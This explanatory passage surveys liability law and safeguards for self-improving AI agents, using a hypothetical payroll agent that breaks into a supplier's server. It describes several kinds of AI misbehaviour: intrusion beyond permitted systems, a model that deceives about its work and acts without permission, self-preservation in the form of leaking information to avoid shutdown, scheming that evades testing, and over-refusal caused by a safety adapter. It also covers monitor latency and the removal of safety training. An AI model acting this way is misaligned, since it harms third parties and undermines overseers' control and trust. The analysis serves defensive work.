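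On learning machines, the European Union takes nearly the opposite view to Matthias. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The maker of the learning lift could not escape liability merely because the lift had changed its own program. (It would probably owe the executive nothing for his missed meeting, however, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.)

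The directive leaves a small version of the responsibility gap by exempting a manufacturer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot excuse itself by not having read the research. If the directive had applied to products sold early in 2025, a developer might have used this exemption for a trait passed on through harmless-looking data. That would have been much harder after the July publication. Member states may withdraw the exemption for particular kinds of product.

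A manufacturer can normally also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a substantial modification, that was within its control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, and its control extends to changes others make with its authorisation or consent. Most developers of rented models can update them at any time, so they may struggle to argue that a model has left their control.

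Unless product-safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is "substantial" if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or raises the level of risk. If an AI system's continuous learning amounts to a substantial modification, another recital treats the system as newly on the market from the moment of the change. A model from 2025 that keeps retraining itself might therefore later come under the new rules. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period within which victims can claim, so in principle that period might never end for a system that kept changing in risky ways.

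Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. That person can escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part the modification did not affect. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to settle their shares. A contract between the companies cannot take away that right.

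The directive covers foreseeable misuse under "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes careless use, such as a factory worker losing concentration, and the predictable behaviour of children. The recitals limit this to behaviour that is lawful and easy to predict, so it probably does not include a manager ordering a theft. When a product is defective, its manufacturer owes no less because someone else's wrongdoing contributed to the harm. If an agent attacks a server because of a false document, and a court decides that a safe agent would have checked the document's claim, the developer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the stranger who wrote it.

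Only individuals can claim under the directive, which is its biggest limit in the payroll case. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property that is not purely professional, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The supplier gets nothing under the directive because it is a company and its files were copied, not destroyed. It would have to claim under other laws, which the directive leaves in place.

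The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for such rules again. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and do not call it innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. However, the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation.

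Italy has partly filled the gap on its own. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets courts presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. Anyone harmed by an AI system can use the presumption, which seems to include companies. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that Britain's Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is still consulting, until January 2027, on whether to bring software and AI under strict product liability.

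### Foreseeable misuse and modified models in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies, enforced mainly through fines. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Unlike the product liability recitals, the definition does not require the behaviour to be lawful. The reference to other systems also suits agents, which may act on text written by another program.

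The duty to assess and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse falls on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. An agent that searches payroll software for flaws probably does not count as high-risk. For systems that do, Mondaq reports that the EU has postponed the duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, they could affect compensation indirectly, because a court must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the damage in question.

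The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the model that the payroll company rents. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies one of these models becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model in the Act's most powerful class, or one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and do not bind the courts.

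The payroll company's retraining would fall far below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the model has 100 billion parameters and the agent's records come to a billion tokens, all the retraining takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, about 17,000 times as much as the retraining.

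The amount of computing used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous the modification is. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects by training it on 6,000 examples, using a tiny fraction of the computing needed to reach the Commission's threshold. A company could change a model's behaviour that much without taking on any new duties as a provider.

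### California's rules on autonomy and incidents

In California, a defendant cannot defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own. This rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it covers both the developer and the payroll company.

The rule was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2025 analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)*, found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with this defence. In its example of a failed attempt, Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02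 in damages and fees.

Business groups feared that AB 316 would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text addresses this by allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law does not make anybody automatically liable, since the victim still has to prove every part of the claim. Matthias argues both that the machine acted by itself and that nobody could have predicted what it did. Under AB 316, a company cannot use the first point as a defence, but it can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

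California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, concerns reporting and transparency, not compensation. A California State Assembly analysis calls its approach "very light-touch". The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and as enacted it requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

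- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour do not count.

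A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

These definitions include both misuse and misalignment, but they apply unevenly because they depend on human oversight. A cyberattack that costs $2 billion may not count if a criminal closely supervises the agent throughout, though it probably counts if the criminal gives the agent a one-sentence instruction and leaves it to work alone. A rule based on oversight avoids the question of what anyone intended, but it can exclude some of the most deliberate crimes.

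The payroll company's break-in would not be reportable. Nobody was hurt, and the supplier's copied files are very unlikely to be worth a billion dollars. Even if version six had hidden its scans from the payroll company's staff, that would not count as the last kind of incident, which concerns deception of the developer. The company itself also has no duty to report, since its retraining used less than a hundred-thousandth of SB 53's computing threshold.

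### Who would pay for the payroll agent's break-in

If the break-in happened in California and nobody intended it, the supplier would probably sue for negligence. It would have to prove that the payroll company or the developer failed to take ordinary care and so caused its loss. Even with that proof it might have trouble, because American courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. If the claim succeeded, the defendants could argue over their shares of the fault. If a jury put 70% on the payroll company and 30% on the developer, the payroll company would end up bearing $140,000 of a $200,000 loss.

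The payroll company would be in a weak position if the agent had changed only its tools, notes and instructions. The company's staff could have read the scanning tool in a few minutes and easily foreseen that following links onto other firms' machines could lead to trespass. The developer would point out that its model had not changed and that the payroll company had built everything around it. To show that the developer was also at fault, the supplier would need evidence that the original model already ignored boundaries, such as a rerun by investigators in which the unmodified model also breaks in.

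If the agent had retrained its own weights, the payroll company could argue more plausibly that nobody could have foreseen the result. But the company had chosen the score, and its staff could have read the training records, though not the weights. The developer's position would depend on who ran the training. If the developer ran it, the developer would have had the records and a chance to test each new version before handing it back. If the payroll company had retrained downloaded weights on its own machines, the developer would have had neither. No known court decision deals with an agent that retrained itself, so these are predictions from general rules.

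The EU directive matters only if an individual suffers damage that it covers. Suppose the same break-in happened in an EU country that had put the directive into effect, and that version six wiped the family photographs that one of the supplier's employees kept on the server. She has no backup and has to pay a specialist to recover them. If a court finds the agent defective, the likely results are these:

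| How the agent changed | AI developer | Payroll company |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained through the developer's own service | Probably liable, because it consented to the retraining | Possibly liable as well, as the maker of the whole agent |
| Retrained from downloaded weights on the payroll company's machines | Liable if the original model was already defective, and perhaps if its licence counts as consent | Probably liable as manufacturer of the modified model |
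| Changed only its tools, notes and instructions | Liable if the model itself was defective | Probably liable as manufacturer of the agent |

The payroll company can be a manufacturer even though it sells no AI, because the directive includes anyone who develops a product for their own use and puts it into service commercially. In the last row, the model is a component of the agent, so the model's manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design. A readable scanning tool would make that fairly easy to prove. The definition of a substantial modification doesn't require a change to the weights, so a new tool that lets an agent reach strangers' servers could qualify, while retraining that only made the agent faster might not.

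Retraining would make the case harder to prove, but the directive eases the victim's burden. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the employee only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works internally. The court must also presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence it holds.

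Several questions about self-directed improvement remain undecided. Under the directive, a "person" must make a substantial modification to be treated as the manufacturer, but here the agent chose the records and started the retraining. Courts will probably attribute the modification to the company that set up the loop, though none has yet done so. It is also unclear whether a developer whose licence permits retraining consents to every result of it. If the developer foresaw in its initial risk assessment that customers' agents might retrain themselves and start attacking outside systems, that change might not count as substantial. The payroll company could then argue that it never became the manufacturer of the modified model.

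The employee's claim could still depend on the classification. If the head of security had ordered the agent to wipe the server, the agent would have worked as its operator intended. A court applying the directive would judge safety by lawful use, so it might find no defect, unless it decided that the public is entitled to expect an agent to refuse such an order. If it found none, the employee would have to sue the head of security under national law, and could also sue the payroll company if that law makes employers liable for what their managers do at work.

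## Safeguards that follow from each classification

A court can order the payroll company to pay for the damage from the break-in, but the company still has to decide what to change before it runs the agent again. Some safeguards work mainly against misuse and others mainly against misalignment, while a few, such as monitoring, help with both.

### Keeping the system away from the wrong people

If the break-in was misuse, the company has to make it harder for malicious people to direct the agent or obtain its weights. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on models that could cause severe harm, gives three ways to argue that people will not succeed in misusing a model. The model may refuse harmful requests, even when users try to trick it. Monitors may catch users who get harmful help before they do too much damage. Or the developer may give access only to people it has reason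 to trust, after checking who they are.

An AI developer can trust customers to different degrees. The framework suggests varying, among other conditions, whether a customer may retrain a model and whether it holds the model's weights. This suits self-improvement, because a customer who can retrain a model can change far more than one who can only send it requests. The developer could let the payroll company's agent edit its own notes and tools from the first day, but allow retraining only once the developer knows who sets the score and what the agent will be working on.

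Vetting works best against strangers, but the head of security would pass any identity check, since she is who she claims to be and her job gives her an honest reason to want an agent that finds flaws. To stop her, the company needs an internal control, such as requiring a second person to approve any change to the objective or the score. Under a similar rule in OpenAI's framework, several people should approve any change that OpenAI's staff make to critical infrastructure, and OpenAI should keep records that let it restore the earlier state. Such a rule would also make it harder for an engineer to plant a hidden loyalty.

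Securing a model's weights prevents a thief from stealing a copy and retraining it. This requires strictly limiting which employees can access the weights and logging who does.

None of these measures changes the agent. If the head of security is honest but the agent has drifted, she will pass every check and version six will still break in.

### Checking what the loop produces

If the break-in was an alignment failure, the company has to examine the score, the training records and each version the loop produces. It has to test every version because a new one can behave worse than the one it replaces. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason in September 2026. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter post that quotes the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, went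 ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. A loop that compared versions only on how many tasks they completed might well have adopted it.

Rare behaviour takes many test runs to detect. If a version breaks in on 1% of runs, the company needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Over 20 rounds, that comes to 6,000 runs. The company should also keep some safety tests out of the loop, because a test used to select versions becomes another proxy objective.

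*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the framework, makes a stronger objection to relying on tests. A scheming model, one that hides its real aims, could act on them so rarely that it never does so in testing but does in use. The critique therefore calls some of OpenAI's proposed evidence of alignment poor, including the good behaviour of earlier models. Their behaviour is especially weak evidence about a self-improving system, because each new version is meant to differ from the last.

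Because tests can miss things, the company also needs to limit what the agent can access and change. OpenAI's framework suggests restricting a model's access to the internet, passwords and files, and how much it can carry over from one session to the next. The last restriction conflicts with self-improvement, which depends on carrying changes over. A workable compromise would let the agent edit its notes and tools but prevent it from changing the scoring program, the list of permitted machines and the activity logs.

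Limits can also fail. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has cut its frontier training off from the live internet. On 20 September, a model in training got limited access through a fault in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies heavily on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure that a model is aligned, and that alignment matters more after release, when the model has wider access. This plan assumes that training comes before use, but the payroll agent learns from its work while it holds real passwords to a real network. One way to separate the stages is to freeze the version in service while training and testing the next one in a sealed copy of the network, though the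 agent would then improve more slowly.

### Monitoring and human approval

Monitoring helps protect against both misuse and misalignment, which is part of what Ngo means when he says the technical work on them overlaps. OpenAI's framework lists it under both, and adds that safeguards designed to stop malicious users can also limit what a misaligned model does.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company built after the Hugging Face attack. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected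 to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. By November, OpenAI could also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

In the worst case under those August targets, an hour passes between the first suspicion and the pause. The payroll agent could copy many files in an hour, so monitoring is a better defence against harm that builds up slowly than against a single quick theft.

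The two risks also call for different evidence. A record of the agent's actions would show that it entered the supplier's server, regardless of who wanted it to. To detect a dishonest manager, a monitor needs to follow the same person across many sessions, because she can split a theft into requests that each look like ordinary security work.

Human approval of changes can also guard against both alignment failure and misuse, but only if the right person approves them. If the head of security approves each version herself, she may notice that an agent has started to drift, but she will not stop her own theft. A colleague who reports to somebody else could catch both. Either approver would need to see more than the score.

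Some measures outside the company also reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these "uniform improvements". Their examples include risk assessments by outsiders with full access to a model, clearer liability for harm, and anything that slows a race between companies or states. They think social measures rarely reduce one risk by increasing the other, and that this is a reason to favour social measures over purely technical ones.

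### Self-improvement in OpenAI's framework

Developers' safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds. A company tests its model and must strengthen its safeguards if the model crosses one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists shared features, such as conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests during training, before release and after release, but notes that each policy takes its own approach.

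OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a "Critical" model could create an unprecedented route to such harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

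The framework rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model can fully automate AI research. The early sign of that is an agent that is better than human research scientists. The late sign is that progress equal to a whole model generation, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), and that this pace lasts for several months. At that speed, the company would have built about three new generations in the first three months, before the late sign was clear. It therefore has to rely mainly on the early sign, although that sign is harder to measure.

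These thresholds measure how much a model speeds up OpenAI's research, so a loop like the payroll company's would not register. Another gap is that versions fine-tuned from a model OpenAI has judged to be below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think they have become significantly more capable. Shao and colleagues found that retraining can make a model less safe. A model can lose its refusals without gaining any ability, and a rule triggered only by new capability would miss that change.

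The table shows what the framework requires when a model reaches High in each category.

| Category | Security for the weights and systems | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Yes, before outside release | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes, for outside release | Yes, for large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None listed | None listed |

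For all three, OpenAI halts further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

### Does only hacking ability trigger misalignment safeguards?

The critique of the framework points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. The table of requirements confirms this, and the requirements are strange. A model that speeds up AI research is the one most likely to shape its successors, yet at High the framework requires OpenAI only to protect it from theft and other intrusions. The framework describes this level as a milestone by which the company should have made progress on the larger investments that Critical will require. The critique tentatively favors having High self-improvement trigger misalignment safeguards for internal use, and the case for this is strong because a model would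 do its research inside the company.

The rest of the framework is less clear-cut, as the critique concedes in a footnote. OpenAI separately lists abilities it is still studying, including "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. If a model has that ability and is High or Critical in any of the three main categories, the framework suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards, but only as a "potential response". An appendix likewise describes the framework's misalignment safeguards as suitable for High capability in any category, and the main text says that the approach to Critical models must withstand both malicious people and misaligned models. The critique is therefore right about what the framework firmly requires at High, but too narrow as an account of what OpenAI said it might do.

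OpenAI changed its practice in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused the activities that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring for signs of misalignment wherever Astra acted as an agent. OpenAI had not formally classified the model as Critical, and it did not stop all work on it.

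On 18 August, OpenAI announced wider changes. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, whatever the subject of the task. These rules can therefore apply to a model with no cybersecurity rating. In November, OpenAI added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

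In practice, hacking ability is no longer the only trigger, but the written thresholds are less clear. The August announcement promised that the framework "will evolve" but did not specify what a High rating in self-improvement would require. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control among its risk tiers, but OpenAI describes that document as a public account of how it meets particular legal obligations and says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The gap between practice and written thresholds matters because a company can drop a practice more quietly than it can change a published threshold.

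OpenAI has also taken a position on the Critical level. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement: "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". This commitment leaves OpenAI to judge what counts as safe.

### When better alignment helps a malicious operator

Safeguards against misalignment can make misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung support this claim by considering who could misuse each of the main alignment techniques.

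The most widely used technique is training on feedback, in which people or another model compare a system's answers and training makes the preferred answers more likely. Developers usually aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make its answers more useful to every user, including one who wants to build a weapon. Harmlessness training is meant to stop the model from helping such a user, but users keep finding prompts that get round it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model that was neither helpful nor honest would be much less dangerous, even without harmlessness training. They add that the researchers who introduced constitutional AI, a version in which a model grades answers against written principles, acknowledged that their method also makes harmful systems easier to train.

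In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of a model's internal activity that goes with a trait such as honesty and strengthen it while the model runs. They can just as easily weaken it, which makes the model more dishonest. Either change requires access to the model's internals, so anyone can make it to an open model, but only the developer or someone who has stolen the weights can make it to a closed one.

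Some researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them. A corrigible system is safer if its developer has made a mistake, but anyone who gains control of it can change it to help with a theft.

Robustness research is a partial exception. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, which would make a model harder to trick without giving anyone a new way to direct it. However, a very robust system may also be harder to redirect if people have chosen its goals badly.

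Most of this argument is inferred from how the techniques work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite many cases of users defeating safety training, but no experiment that measures misuse before and after an alignment technique is applied. They call the matter "necessarily speculative". Wallace and colleagues give them some support by showing, in a study of gpt-oss, that an attacker can remove the protective effects of training and keep the useful ones.

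One reply is that alignment increases misuse only if the system serves too few people. If it gives weight to the interests of everyone its actions affect, it will not help a malicious user harm any of them. An agent aligned with the payroll company, its supplier and the public would look for flaws in the company's software but refuse to steal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this defeats the claim that alignment increases misuse by definition. They think the reply is much weaker in practice, because anyone who can retrain the system can use the same techniques that aligned it with a wide group to align it with a narrow one. Static alignment would also hinder a long criminal plan, because the system would not follow later changes in what its operator wants.

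OpenAI's current guidelines for its models are meant to combine loyalty to the user with protection for others. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and includes minimising harm among its five main values. Human intent here means the intent of users, developers and OpenAI together. The supplier in the payroll case is none of these, so its protection depends on the value of minimising harm. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the guidelines.

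Because of the trade-off, the payroll company is better off having a second person check the head of security's instructions before it makes the agent more faithful. It loses little by adding the check first, while a more faithful agent without the check would give a dishonest manager a better tool.

### An add-on aimed at both risks

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, September 2026) tries to avoid the trade-off by reducing both misuse and misalignment with one small addition to a model. Lowet and Kurzeja started from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, a long statement of the values that should guide the model. They had Claude Opus 5 extract its principles, invent situations that put each one under pressure, and write about 18,000 documents in which an AI behaves well. Some documents are conversations in which a user asks for difficult advice, and the rest are stories.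 None contains a harmful request or an attempt to trick a model.

They then had Claude write a second set of documents in the same way from a handbook on careful work that contains nothing about values. Training on any large set of artificial documents changes a model's style and habits, so they used the second set to measure those side effects and subtract them.

One version of the method uses low-rank adapters. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, an adapter adds a correction BA, where B is a tall, thin table and A a short, wide one. For a table of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, a full correction would need four million numbers, whereas an adapter of rank 4 needs only 16,000. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one adapter on the constitution documents (C) and one on the control documents (K), and ran the model with the weights

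W + α(B_C A_C − B_K A_K).

The number α sets the adapter's strength. At 0 the adapter does nothing, and at 1 it has the strength used in training. Another version leaves the weights alone and adds a similar correction to the model's internal activity. Either kind of add-on has fewer than half a million parameters for a model with 4 billion.

The add-ons helped most clearly against attackers who start innocently and gradually ask for more over several messages. With the control subtracted, the share of these attacks that failed was about 30 percentage points higher than for the undefended model; without the subtraction, it was about 15 points higher. Written safety instructions did as well as the add-ons against several one-message attacks, but stopped working when Lowet and Kurzeja put long passages from old books between the instructions and the attack. The add-ons kept working because they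 act on every token.

The add-ons also reduced misalignment. In one test, a model with email access could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down, and the add-ons almost completely stopped it from doing so. But on a broader set of tests, a much simpler method that only makes a model more inclined to refuse also improved the results, so some of the gain may come from general reluctance rather than better values.

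That reluctance extends to harmless requests. At normal strength, the model refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of them in two tests designed to provoke needless refusals. It also became worse at coding and using tools, while its general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. A provider can reduce these side effects by turning α down for ordinary customers and up for suspicious sessions. However, a hacking agent like the payroll company's needs the coding and tool-use skills that became worse.

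The main results come from a single model with 4 billion parameters. Effects were smaller and less consistent in three other model families, and no model tested had more than 8 billion parameters. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attackers who can see the adapter and work against it. Their method is for a provider that runs the model for its customers, and someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the adapter off.

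They found that training on the harmless control documents alone made the model easier to attack, which agrees with Shao and colleagues' finding that harmless practice can weaken safety behaviour. They also found that adapters trained on a base model still worked after the model's developer had trained it much further. A provider might therefore attach the same adapter to each new version that a loop produces, as long as the agent cannot change α. Nobody has yet shown that this works over many rounds.

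### What a wrong label costs

The payroll company can work out how much it would lose by choosing safeguards for the wrong risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all its expected harm comes either from misuse or from drift, and that vetting operators removes 80% of the misuse harm and none of the drift harm. Testing every version removes 70% of the drift harm. It also removes 20% of the misuse harm, because testers sometimes notice that somebody has trained an agent to steal.

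If misuse makes up a share m of the expected harm, vetting leaves 1 − 0.8m of the total. Testing leaves 0.8m + 0.3(1 − m), or 0.3 + 0.5m. If the company does both and their effects multiply, 0.16m + 0.3(1 − m) remains.

| Misuse as a share of expected harm | Harm left with vetting | Harm left with testing | Harm left with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 22% |
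| 90% | 28% | 75% | 17% |

The two safeguards are equally good when 1 − 0.8m = 0.3 + 0.5m, which gives a misuse share of about 54%. Vetting is better above that share and testing is better below it. A wrong label adds little harm when the true share is near 54%, and adds more the further away it is. If the true share is 60% and the company chooses testing, 60% of the harm remains, compared with 52% under vetting. If only 20% of the harm is misuse and the company dismisses its manager, vets her successor and changes nothing else, 84% of the harm remains, compared with 40% under testing. With expected harm of $1 million a year, the difference is $440,000 a year.

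A correct label can also become outdated once the company acts on it. Suppose misuse causes 60% of the harm and drift causes the other 40%. If vetting cuts the misuse share from 60 points to 12, then 52% of the original harm remains, and more than three quarters of that comes from drift. The company should therefore spend its next dollar on testing.

The figures for both safeguards are based on the assumption that testing catches the same proportion of thieves whether or not the company has vetted them. But a thief who gets past vetting may be more skilled than most and may also hide from the testers. If testing catches only thieves whom vetting would have stopped, 24% of the harm remains in the middle row, not 22%. The difference is small because most of the harm that testing prevents comes from drift.

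The same numbers can be used to calculate how much an investigation is worth. Suppose the company can afford only one safeguard, and thinks it equally likely that misuse accounts for 20% or 90% of its expected harm. Without investigating, it should choose vetting, which leaves 56% of the harm on average. If it first finds out which figure is right, it can choose testing if the answer is 20% and vetting if it is 90%, which leaves an average of 34%. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $220,000 for a year's benefit from knowing the answer. If it can afford both safeguards, it can reduce the harm to about 22% on average without investigating.
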